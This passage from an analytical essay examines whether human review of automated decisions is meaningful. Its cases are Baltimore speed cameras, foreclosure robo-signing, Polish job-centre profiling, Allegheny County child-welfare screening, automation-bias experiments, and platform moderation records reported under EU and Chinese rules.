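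The contractors had little reason to be careful, because the city paid them for each ticket. State law at the time banned such fees only where a contractor operated the cameras on a local government's behalf. The *2014 End of Session Wrap-Up* (2014) from MACo, Maryland's association of counties, describes a reform that banned per-ticket fees more generally and required each local camera program to have an ombudsman who could cancel wrong tickets without a court hearing. In *Mayor Rawlings-Blake's Statement on Inspector General's Speed Camera Report* (2014), the mayor also promised to adopt the inspector general's recommendations.

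When the city restarted the program, it required three reviews of each ticket, one by the contractor and two by city staff or police. The Baltimore Department of Audits' *Performance Audit of Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System*, which covers July 2017 to April 2018, found that one officer had signed both the second and the third review of the same ticket. But the city's transportation department reported that reviewers had rejected about 24,000 possible speeding violations in those ten months, about 3% of the total it gave. The auditors had doubts about the figure, partly because the department had first told them that it kept no such records. If the figure is right, reviewers were not approving everything, though nobody knows how many errors they missed.

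Maryland law now also makes contractors pay damages if more than 5% of the violations they submit are erroneous. This gives them a reason to check their own work, but only if someone notices the errors, because a contractor's error rate appears to be zero when an officer approves everything without reading it.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 467 (House Bill 343)* (2025) now lets a technician, who may work for the agency under contract, sign the statement in place of a police officer. It also requires officers and technicians to complete training in how to interpret the images before they sign. The training addresses the inexperience that the council committee complained about, but the law does not limit how many tickets one person may sign in a day.

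### Robo-signed foreclosure affidavits

In roughly half of US states, a lender that wants to take a borrower's home has to go to court. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who has personally checked the loan records. After house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, needed huge numbers of these affidavits. Their own systems or outside law firms prepared the documents, and a small group of employees signed them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. No algorithm decided who should lose a home, so the comparison with automated decisions is looser than in the other two cases, but the signature had much the same role, as it was meant to show a judge that a person had checked the company's records.

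The practice came to light mainly because homeowners' lawyers questioned the people who signed. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at the servicer GMAC Mortgage, testified in Florida in 2009 and again in Maine in 2010. He signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, which left 58 seconds for each if he did nothing else in a 160-hour working month. He testified that he did not read the affidavits in full or check that the supporting documents were attached, and that he did not sign in front of the notary who certified his signature.

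GMAC called the problem a technical defect and said the facts in the affidavits were accurate. In September 2010 it stopped evictions in 23 states while it checked its files, and several larger banks soon halted foreclosures as well. The judge in the Maine case did not accept that the defect was merely technical. He set aside his ruling against the homeowner, found that GMAC had submitted Stephan's affidavit in bad faith, and noted that a Florida court had already penalised the company for similar conduct in 2006.

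Federal banking regulators then examined 14 large servicers and published the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* in April 2011. They found that signers often had not checked the documents or did not know the facts they swore to, and that servicers had too few trained staff for the volume. But in the roughly 2,800 foreclosure files they reviewed, the borrowers were nearly always seriously behind on their payments. Only a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was protected as a member of the armed forces.

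This partly supports GMAC's claim that most of the unread affidavits were true. The examiners relied largely on the servicers' own files and did not reconstruct each borrower's full payment history, so they could have missed a borrower who appeared to be behind only because the servicer had recorded a payment wrongly. The regulators ordered the servicers to hire independent consultants for a much larger review, but ended most of that work early, in January 2013, and replaced it with cash payments to borrowers. No reliable count of wrongful foreclosures ever appeared.

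In February 2012 the five largest servicers reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money went towards reducing or refinancing loans, and about $1.5 billion was set aside for people who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011. The settlement required signers to review the records personally, as the law already did. To address the causes of the haste, it also required servicers to employ enough staff, give them reasonable time to check documents, and stop paying employees or outside firms by volume in ways that encouraged carelessness.

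### Why unread approvals paid off

All three organisations made it easy to sign without looking. Cigna's doctors could deny fifty claims with a few clicks, Baltimore's officers received tickets that a contractor had already prepared, and Stephan's affidavits arrived complete except for his signature. Disagreeing took extra time in each case, and pressure to be productive made that time harder to spare. Cigna tracked how many claims its doctors cleared, Baltimore's contractors earned more from each additional ticket, and servicers had far more foreclosures than their signers could check.

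Mistakes, by contrast, cost the organisations very little. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims of $200 each. If 5% of the patients appeal and all of them win, the insurer pays $10,000 and keeps $190,000. A driver may likewise pay a $40 fine rather than spend a day in court contesting it. A wrong foreclosure is much more serious for the homeowner, but to contest it she had to find a lawyer who thought of questioning the signer. Reviewers usually lost nothing when they approved a wrong decision, while Day got into trouble for working slowly.

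These cases don't prove that most of the decisions were wrong. The rules behind PXDX, for example, may well have been correct for most claims. Cigna's 5% is a forecast of appeals, so it doesn't measure the share of denials that were mistaken. Only Baltimore's audit and the regulators' foreclosure review tried to measure errors, which were common in the first and apparently rare in the second. Journalists and lawyers also found these cases because something had gone visibly wrong, so the cases are a poor guide to how often sign-off rules produce token reviews.

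Review times show more about how a case was reviewed than about whether the decision was right. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short shows that the doctor did not examine the case. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a doctor who spends four minutes on a file may have found everything that matters or may have spent the time pasting in the reasons for a denial.

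## Why caseworkers who try to review still follow the system

In 2014 Polish job centres began to sort unemployed people with an algorithm. Clerks could change its result, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry data in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The clerks met each person, asked questions and typed in the answers themselves, so the low figure isn't a sign of batch approvals like those at Cigna. Reviewers can accept a computer's result almost every time without trying to get around a rule. Some know too little to challenge the result, and others don't have the time.

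### Polish job centres

The Polish system scored each person on 24 questions and assigned one of three profiles. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from existing records, and the clerk filled in the rest during an interview. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. The system put about a third of unemployed people in the third profile, which was for those with the lowest "employment potential". They lost access to the regular programmes, and most job centres offered them nothing else.

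A clerk had to type a justification to change a profile, but not to accept it. The software warned that it registered every change, and the ministry could check the reasons. Clerks also had very little time. In 2014 each was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and in December of that year the average interview took 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less.

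A small calculation shows how much an unequal duty to give reasons can matter. Suppose a clerk would give up ten minutes of her own time to save someone from a wrong profile, and would be just as sorry to replace a right profile with a wrong one. If she is confident to degree *p* that the computed profile is wrong, and a change takes *k* minutes of writing, she will change it only if

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > *k*

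When changing a profile takes no extra time, the caseworker changes it if she is more than 50% sure it is wrong. If the change requires five minutes of writing, she must be more than 75% sure, and if it requires ten, she leaves the profile as it is even when she is certain. She may therefore read every answer carefully and still leave a profile that she thinks is probably wrong.

Besides the time spent writing, fear of blame can discourage caseworkers from overriding the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that people may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. A clerk can blame the computer if she follows a wrong recommendation, but has only her own judgement to point to if she overrides a right one. *Between the Algorithm’s Recommendation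 and the Individual’s Will* makes the general point that an organisation can distribute the burden of justification in a way that makes it harder to depart from the machine's recommendation.

One argument for the Polish rule is that a written reason lets someone else check for favouritism. Policymakers had criticised the earlier system for leaving room for arbitrary decisions. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas, gives this concern some support. It describes clerks who adjusted profiles to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Requiring a reason for agreement as well would make the burden equal, but clerks with five minutes per interview might paste in a stock sentence.

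The 0.58% figure also understates clerks' influence on the results, because it counts only changes made after the software had calculated a profile. Clerks had more freedom when they entered the answers, and a clerk who chose answers to reach a particular profile did not need to override the software afterwards. One question was about what made it hard for the person to take a job, and homelessness was not among its 22 possible answers. Some clerks picked whatever seemed closest, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile regardless of the automatic score.

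Niklas found that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. The low override rate therefore didn't distinguish clerks who deferred to the system from those who disagreed without overriding it. Nearly half of the clerks (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew they could.

Unemployed people could not easily point out mistakes. The ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire and its answer choices because it feared people would lie to get a better profile. Some people did not know that they were being profiled or which profile they had received. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, gathered statistics from 100 job centres, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right of appeal. Poland's constitutional court later criticised the lack of legal rules for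 requesting a different profile. Joanna Mazur of the University of Warsaw recounts that the government withdrew the algorithm in 2019, after the court's ruling.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, returns to the Polish case and argues that earlier research on oversight focused too much on the limits of human thinking. She groups the other influences on clerks under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The typed justification and the short interviews fit her argument, since either could lead clerks to agree with the system almost every time, even if they had no bias towards computers.

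### Too little information to disagree

A careful reviewer may also be right to follow the system. Suppose that a decision has two possible answers, that the software gets 98% of cases right, and that a clerk who reads the same file would get 90% right on her own. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree in 11.6% of cases. The clerk is the one who is wrong in 9.8% and the software in only 1.8%, so the software is right in about 84% of their disagreements. In general, if *s* is the software's accuracy and *r* is the reviewer's, the software is right in this share of disagreements:

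*s*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*s*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *s*)]

The share is above one half whenever *s* is greater than *r*. A clerk who knows both numbers and has no other information should defer to the system every time, which makes her catch rate zero.

It matters a great deal whether the reviewer can see anything that could show the output to be wrong. If the clerk can call the employer and so reach 99% accuracy, she is right in about two-thirds of her disagreements with the software. If she sees that the payroll record belongs to someone with a different date of birth, she can be nearly certain that the output is wrong in that case, however good the software usually is.

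From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to pick out childcare benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials had to review high-scoring applications by hand but received no information about why the scores were high. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who did not know this could not discount it, and would have struggled to tell a false alarm from a real problem for which they had not yet found evidence.

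The officials could still ask parents for documents, and the model was only one cause of the scandal that followed. Under the strict rules of the time, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit. These rules made the missing explanation more harmful, because an official who searched a file for whatever had made the model flag it had a good chance of finding some defect.

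Some errors are visible only when many cases are compared. Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used a model to select benefit claims for fraud checks. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. An investigator might clear every innocent person she was sent and still not notice this pattern. She also never sees the people whom the model wrongly passed over. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the agency had stopped using the model before Sweden's privacy regulator finished inspecting it, and had told the regulator that it had no current plans to resume. The withdrawal does not show how many of the model's errors investigators had been correcting.

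### Rare errors

The better a system is, the less often its reviewers see a mistake, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Bombs were far more common than that in the test by Ghylin and colleagues, so the airport screeners' scores may overstate how well people find bombs at a real checkpoint.

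Part of this effect may come from the habit of pressing the same key. In a 2007 experiment by Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, volunteers who could take back their last answer missed far fewer rare targets, which suggests that some of them had noticed the target a moment too late. In later experiments with harder luggage images, letting people correct their answers did not always help. Reviewing benefit files is a different task, but a clerk also gives the same answer hundreds of times in a row, and if the "approve" button sends the letter immediately, she has no chance to reconsider.

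A medical trial tested a sharper change by giving 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowering its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. *npj Digital Medicine* published the trial in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, and Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

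Since the AI was wrong every time in the last block, a physician could be right there only by rejecting its answer. The 58% accuracy in that block therefore means that physicians caught 58% of the AI's errors, which is well short of reliable but also far from blind obedience. They were much worse at noticing that the system as a whole had failed. Only 12.5% of them, or six people, mentioned without prompting that it had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

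One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. This did not improve performance, and in the last block that group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and images in that block, so a physician's first impression may have been unreliable. The result is therefore a weaker guide to cases in which the reviewer has good evidence of her own. The trial also tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. Even so, the result is evidence against the assumption that asking reviewers to think first is enough.

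### Experiments on automation bias

The evidence on whether people defer to machines more than they should is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. Some compare how people perform when the machine is right and when it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

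In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants. Participants also saw other information in the case suggesting that the advice might be wrong. They did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the experiments.

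This is good evidence against the idea that officials trust algorithms more than people. But it doesn't show that review catches errors, because an official who trusts a wrong algorithm as much as a wrong colleague still lets the error through. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare-benefit scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

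Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a larger experiment, this one on discrimination, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve decisions, choosing each time between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

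About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would usually have earned more by following the grades, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the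 fair AI, while those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men.

An AI can thus shift the overall pattern of decisions even when people reject many of its recommendations. The professionals' override count would suggest vigorous oversight, but they did not mainly reject the unfair recommendations, and some overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. This is also the best argument for making reviewers explain their overrides.

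Interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals help explain the result. They said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. The stakes in the experiment were a few euros, so people making real hiring decisions might take more care. But they also have less time and more reason to fear displeasing a manager.

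### Allegheny County's call screeners

The best evidence that reviewers can correct a faulty system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to order an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has shown screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the child will be removed from home or that someone will call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the software marks the case for a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

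The county later discovered that the software sometimes read zeros in place of facts from a family's records. Screeners therefore saw miscalculated scores, although most were only slightly off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with those the tool should have shown, though even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction.

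Screeners ordered an investigation in 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but in only 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the other families in that range, so the screeners seem to have picked out cases that needed attention.

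The screeners had paid some attention to the tool. Among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they sent on rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined the data again in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), using a statistical model that allowed for differences between screeners, months and types of allegation. They confirmed that screeners usually overrode wrong scores appropriately, but also found a slight automation bias where closing a case required a supervisor's approval. For example, when the mandatory mark was missing by mistake, the odds of an investigation were about a fifth lower.

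In their estimates, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than for correctly scored cases with the same true score. If screeners had only recognized the faulty scores and corrected for them, they would have treated the two groups alike. A likely explanation is that the underestimated cases were more serious in ways that even the correct score did not capture. Fogliato and colleagues warn that the fault did not affect cases at random, so some of the apparent error correction may be screeners responding to a worrying call, as they would have done without any score. Responding this way is still useful review, but it doesn't require anyone to notice that the software is broken.

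A person handled every case in both Allegheny County and Poland, so both would have had a review rate of 100%. Yet Allegheny's screeners rejected a third of the mandatory marks, while Poland's clerks changed one profile in 170. The extra work of disagreeing cannot be the whole explanation, because the screeners faced it too. A supervisor who can discuss the case may deter disagreement less than a green warning and having to type a reason for the ministry, though nobody has tested this.

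The screeners' information was probably more important. They heard the call, which the tool did not use, and could open the family's records, which still held the correct history when the software had read a zero. This evidence could make them more accurate than the tool in exactly the cases where it failed. A Polish clerk also learned a good deal from the interview, but she entered it into the questionnaire, so the profile already reflected much of what she knew. She had no correct profile to compare it with either, because "employment potential" was whatever the algorithm calculated.

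De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite the screeners' time to inspect the data and their experience making these decisions without a score. The tool showed no reasons for its scores. The researchers think reasons might have exposed the fault or persuaded screeners not to look at the original records. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four similar conditions for effective review by clinicians: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The screeners had most of these. The Polish clerks had the authority on paper but very little time, and the Dutch officials lacked the knowledge.

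The Allegheny researchers studied past decisions, so they could not vary these conditions one at a time to see which mattered most. Experience may be the hardest to preserve. The screeners had learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired after its arrival would correct it equally well.

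## Automated moderation recorded as human review

Unlike the cases in Poland and Allegheny County, a post on a large social media platform may never reach a person. Software can flag the post as a likely violation, remove it, and reject the user's complaint. A person may step in at any of these steps or at none, so the number of human reviews a platform reports depends on which steps it counts and how it fills in a form about each removal.

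### China's reviewer ratio

On 9 January 2019 the China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, published rules requiring short-video platforms to have at least one reviewer for every thousand new videos they publish in a day. Earlier Chinese rules had called for a review team suited to the size of the service but didn't define what that meant, the lawyer Wu Danjun explains in *“最严”短视频审查新规*, a commentary from the law firm Guantao on the "strictest" review rules so far. The ratio has no legal force, but the association can criticise or expel members that ignore it and report suspected offences to the authorities. Members have reason to take this seriously because the state broadcasting regulator governs the association, according to Shen's report for the news site TechNode.

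A reviewer who has to look at 1,000 videos in an eight-hour shift has 28.8 seconds for each. If reviewers get two days off a week, the time drops to about 21 seconds, too short to watch a one-minute video at normal speed. The rules also require platforms to check titles, descriptions and comments before they appear.

Wu expects platforms to let software screen every video first. The software would publish a video if it found no banned words or images, and send only suspicious videos to a person. If it sent 5% of all videos to reviewers, each reviewer would receive 50 a day and have more than nine minutes for each. That is enough time for careful review, but no reviewer would see the other 95%, including any violations the software had missed. A platform can meet the ratio whether its staff review every video or only the suspicious ones. The required number of staff depends on how many videos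 the platform publishes, so a platform whose software wrongly blocks many videos needs fewer reviewers.

### The EU's 24-hour target for hate speech

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed on a code of conduct with the European Commission, promising to assess most notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Other platforms joined later. To check whether the platforms keep this promise, organisations in many EU countries send them notices over a few weeks and record what happens. In spring 2021, 35 organisations sent 4,543 notices from 22 countries in about six weeks, according to eucrim's *Commission*, a note in a law journal.

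The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) shows that the platforms assessed 90.4% of the notices within 24 hours in 2020, 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022. Only TikTok got faster in 2022. The share of reported content they removed fell from 71% in 2020 to 62.5% in 2021, then rose slightly to 63.6% in 2022, even though assessments had become much slower. The 24-hour figure is therefore a poor guide to what the platforms decided.

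Under a revised code from January 2025, platforms commit to using "best efforts" to review at least two-thirds of the notices they receive from "Monitoring Reporters" within 24 hours (European Commission, 2025). Monitoring Reporters are public or non-profit bodies with expertise in hate speech. The 2022 result would have narrowly missed the two-thirds target. Auditors must also check the platforms' compliance every year.

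The first test under the revised EU code on illegal hate speech ran in November and December 2025. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube generally reviewed most of the notices within 24 hours, according to CADE's *First results published under revised EU code on illegal hate speech*. But Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code* reports that a significant share of the cases ended in a dispute or a different classification.

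A platform that knows when a test will happen could put extra moderators on hate speech for those weeks and move notices from familiar organisations to the front of the queue. *More Than Just Rules* (2026) describes how INACH, a network of monitoring groups, has helped to run the tests. The revised code also brings platforms, monitors and the Commission together every year, according to a commentary from the Hebrew University. These contacts help moderators learn what is illegal in each country, but they also make the monitors easy to recognise.

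There is no direct evidence that platforms have given monitors special treatment. If they tried to in 2022, they did it badly, since they missed the deadline for more than a third of the notices. But ordinary users may have waited even longer. To find out, someone would have to send similar notices from monitors' accounts and from unknown accounts, both during the test weeks and outside them.

*Rights without reach* describes how HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported 301 posts and comments to five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. Facebook answered 80% of the reports within 24 hours, Instagram 63% and X 99%. These figures provide a partial check on the official results and do not suggest that those results are far too favourable, though HateAid is not an ordinary user either.

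HateAid's results for YouTube depend heavily on whether unanswered reports are counted. Of the decisions YouTube communicated in 2024, it made 92% within 24 hours, but it communicated no decision on 48% of the reports. HateAid therefore got a decision within a day on only about 48% of all its reports.

The 24-hour target also does not establish that a person assessed anything. Software that rejects every notice after one second would meet it perfectly.

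### Two records of the same decisions

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires more detail about who or what made a decision. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must explain the decision in a "statement of reasons" and send a record to a public database. Large platforms also publish regular transparency reports with totals for all their moderation.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists two required fields about automation for each record in the database. In the first, the platform states whether software detected the content ("yes" or "no"). In the second, it classifies the decision as "fully automated", "partially automated" or "not automated". The database rejects any other value, but it accepts a permitted value even if it is false. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) explains that the records go to the database automatically. A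 single setting in a platform's software can therefore label millions of decisions as human.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the two channels after the Commission had introduced common templates to make them match. They analysed all 630 million records that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The table covers actions that the platforms took on their own initiative for violations of their own rules. The last column counts partially automated decisions as automated, as Trujillo and colleagues did for this comparison.

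| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the transparency report (millions) | Share of automated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | Similar in both |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | Similar in both |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | Similar in both |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | Much higher in the report |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | Much higher in the report |
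| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | Much higher in the report |
| X | None | 20.87 | No records to compare |

X sent the database only about 220,000 records, roughly 1% of the 21 million actions in its report. It marked nearly all of them as not automated, although it had acted on nearly every item the same day the item appeared. The database stores dates but not times, so it can't show whether X took seconds or hours. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although their transparency reports described extensive automated moderation.

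The same contradictions appeared when the database was new. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examined the 353 million records from the database's first 100 days, starting in September 2023. X had marked all of its records as not automated. But in a transparency report for an overlapping period, X attributed 74.3% of its 2 million actions against accounts, and 36.5% of its 56,000 actions against content, to automated means. If people handled the rest, X's human-review rate was about 27% in its report, compared with 100% in the database.

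Facebook's figures differ even more. According to its report for part of 2023, software removed 94% of the content Facebook took down, which leaves about 6% for people. In the database, Facebook labelled almost all its decisions "partially automated". If that label is taken to mean that a person reviewed each decision, the review rate is nearly 100%.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, checked the database again with records from July to October 2024. X still marked 99% of its decisions as purely manual and reported acting on the day of posting. They found no statistically significant change since 2023.

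### Inflation, ambiguous fields or separate systems

The errors do not seem to be deliberate attempts to overstate human involvement, although platforms could have a motive, because users and regulators may trust a decision more if they think a person made it. X published the contradictory figures itself, in one of the most detailed transparency reports of the eight, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to hide automation. Some errors also run in the opposite direction. In 2023 TikTok reported that it had removed 45% of non-advertising content automatically, while the automated share in its database records was 95%. The two periods overlapped only in part, but a platform trying to exaggerate human review would not have recorded such a high automated share in the database.

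For Facebook and Instagram, an ambiguous form is a better explanation. Under the Commission's guidance, a decision is fully automated if the "entire decision-process" took place without human intervention. In their first audit, Trujillo and colleagues could not find a definition of that process. Meta, which owns both platforms, has people check its software's accuracy. If those checks are part of the process, Meta can call every removal partially automated even when nobody looked at the post. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with this reading and propose counting a decision as fully automated unless a person was directly involved with the specific post or account. Data-protection lawyers have a similar dispute about how to distinguish real from nominal human involvement.

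The Commission revised the form in July 2025. Its list of changes contains many new categories of violation, such as cyberbullying of girls, but nothing about the automation fields.

Ambiguity explains X's records less easily, because "not automated" is wrong for an action that software took alone. The label could still be accurate for the records X chose to send. X submits statements only about illegal content that someone has reported, and it stated in its transparency report that people oversee all such reports. If so, the figure is 100% because X left out of the database the millions of actions it took on its own initiative. For an inspector, the result is much the same as at the welfare office that reclassified 800 refusals as routine checks.

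Other entries make this charitable reading harder to accept. Almost all of X's records in late 2025 concerned "synthetic media", a category for material such as AI-generated images, and only a few dozen concerned text. X's records also show action on the day of posting in practically every case, which would require someone to find the item, report it and get a decision before midnight. X's software may fill in default values, for example by copying the date of the decision into the field for the date of posting. The "not automated" label could then be a default too.

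Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X produce the database records and the transparency reports. On their scale from 1 to 5, X got the lowest possible score for its records but tied for the highest score for its reports. YouTube's figures for advertisements also suggest separate systems. Its database records and transparency reports agree on the number of actions to within 2%, but differ greatly on how many were automated. Some mistakes benefit nobody. Tessa and colleagues found that on one day in May 2024, TikTok sent more than 12,000 records in which it had apparently moderated content before anyone posted it.

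Separate systems explain how a contradiction arises but not why a company leaves it uncorrected. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over transparency, and X was still submitting the same kind of records two years later. X seems at least indifferent to whether the records are right. The Commission would need X's internal logs to prove deliberate inflation.

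Outsiders can look for traces of human work in the public records, but the traces are hard to interpret. LinkedIn's moderation actions drop sharply at weekends, when fewer moderators work. Its users also post less then, so the drop does not prove that moderators made the decisions.

A sudden peak in decisions is just as ambiguous. YouTube recorded 732,400 decisions on 5 October 2023, compared with 112,800 on a typical day. Nearly all of the decisions that day disabled advertisements, supposedly without automation, which the first audit called implausible. An employee may have blocked a few advertisers, and software may then have disabled all their advertisements. A handful of human decisions would then appear in the log as hundreds of thousands.

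### Complaints that TikTok answered after exactly 30 minutes

A user who disagrees with a decision can complain to the platform, and the Digital Services Act requires a person to be involved in deciding the complaint. Platforms may use software to decide the original notice, but they must tell the person who sent it that they did so.

HateAid tested both stages. It reported items that lawyers had judged very probably illegal, then filed complaints against 134 of the refusals. In 2024 TikTok took exactly 30 minutes to answer 62% of the reports it processed and 76% of the complaints. Other answers came after exact multiples of half an hour, such as 1 day, 7 hours and 30 minutes. The pattern was less common in 2025 but still covered 36% of reports. TikTok never told HateAid that it had used automation.

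TikTok says that software first checks a reported item against TikTok's rules. If the software finds no violation, a moderator then checks whether the item is illegal. A quick removal could therefore be automatic, but a refusal should always involve a person. Of the items HateAid reported in 2024, TikTok removed only 26% after the first notice. That is too few to account for all the 30-minute answers, so many of them must have been refusals.

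The regular intervals show that software timed the answers, but a moderator could still have made each decision within the half hour while the system held back the message. TikTok's handling of "algospeak" strengthens the case against it. Users of algospeak replace letters or words with emojis or foreign characters so that filters miss an insult people can still read. In 2024 TikTok gave no decision for at least three months on 71% of HateAid's reports about such comments. If moderators had been reading the reports, they should have been able to decide most of them, though a long queue for human review could also explain the delay.

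The evidence against X is weaker. X decided 30% of HateAid's reports in under ten minutes and 88% of the complaints in under an hour. HateAid doubts that people could work so fast, but a moderator with a short queue can read a brief post in seconds. X also removed 74% of the reported items, more than any other platform, and reversed its decision in about a fifth of the complaints.

Facebook handled complaints faster in 2025 than in 2024, which would count as an improvement under a deadline, but a smaller share of complaints succeeded. In 2024, half of complaints took more than seven days to handle, and 37.5% succeeded. In 2025, Facebook answered 94% within three days, and only 6% succeeded. Instagram's success rate fell from 33% to zero.

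Meta loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025, which may explain part of the fall, although illegal content remained illegal. HateAid's sample is small and not representative, and some of the posts were insults whose legality lawyers might dispute. Still, when a complaint system almost never reverses a decision, there is little sign that anyone is reconsidering the posts.

### Counts of moderators and complaints

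Platforms also have to report how many moderators they employ, but the figures for late 2025 are difficult to use. The reports break down moderators by language, so a person who speaks three languages can appear three times. Facebook and Instagram share Meta's moderators, so adding the two platforms' figures counts them twice. Some of these moderators also handle Spanish or Portuguese posts from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without assigning them a language or explaining what they do. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

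To apply something like China's ratio, an inspector would first have to find out how many hours these people spend on European posts. Even then, the inspector could not tell from the headcount whether they examine individual posts, label examples to train software or check samples of its decisions.

Platforms can also differ in what they count as a complaint, as they did under an earlier law in Germany, the Network Enforcement Act. It required large social networks to publish, every six months, the number of complaints they received about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported complaints about only 1,704 items, while Twitter and YouTube each reported more than 200,000. Facebook users could flag a post with the ordinary reporting tool or find a separate form for complaints under the German law, and Facebook counted only complaints made through the form.

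In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million. The office found that Facebook's complaint form was too hard to find and that its report gave the public a distorted picture of the amount of illegal content and how Facebook dealt with it. Facebook replied that its reports complied with the law, which it considered unclear. The total could mislead even without invented entries because it counted only complaints made through the form, which left out most complaints.

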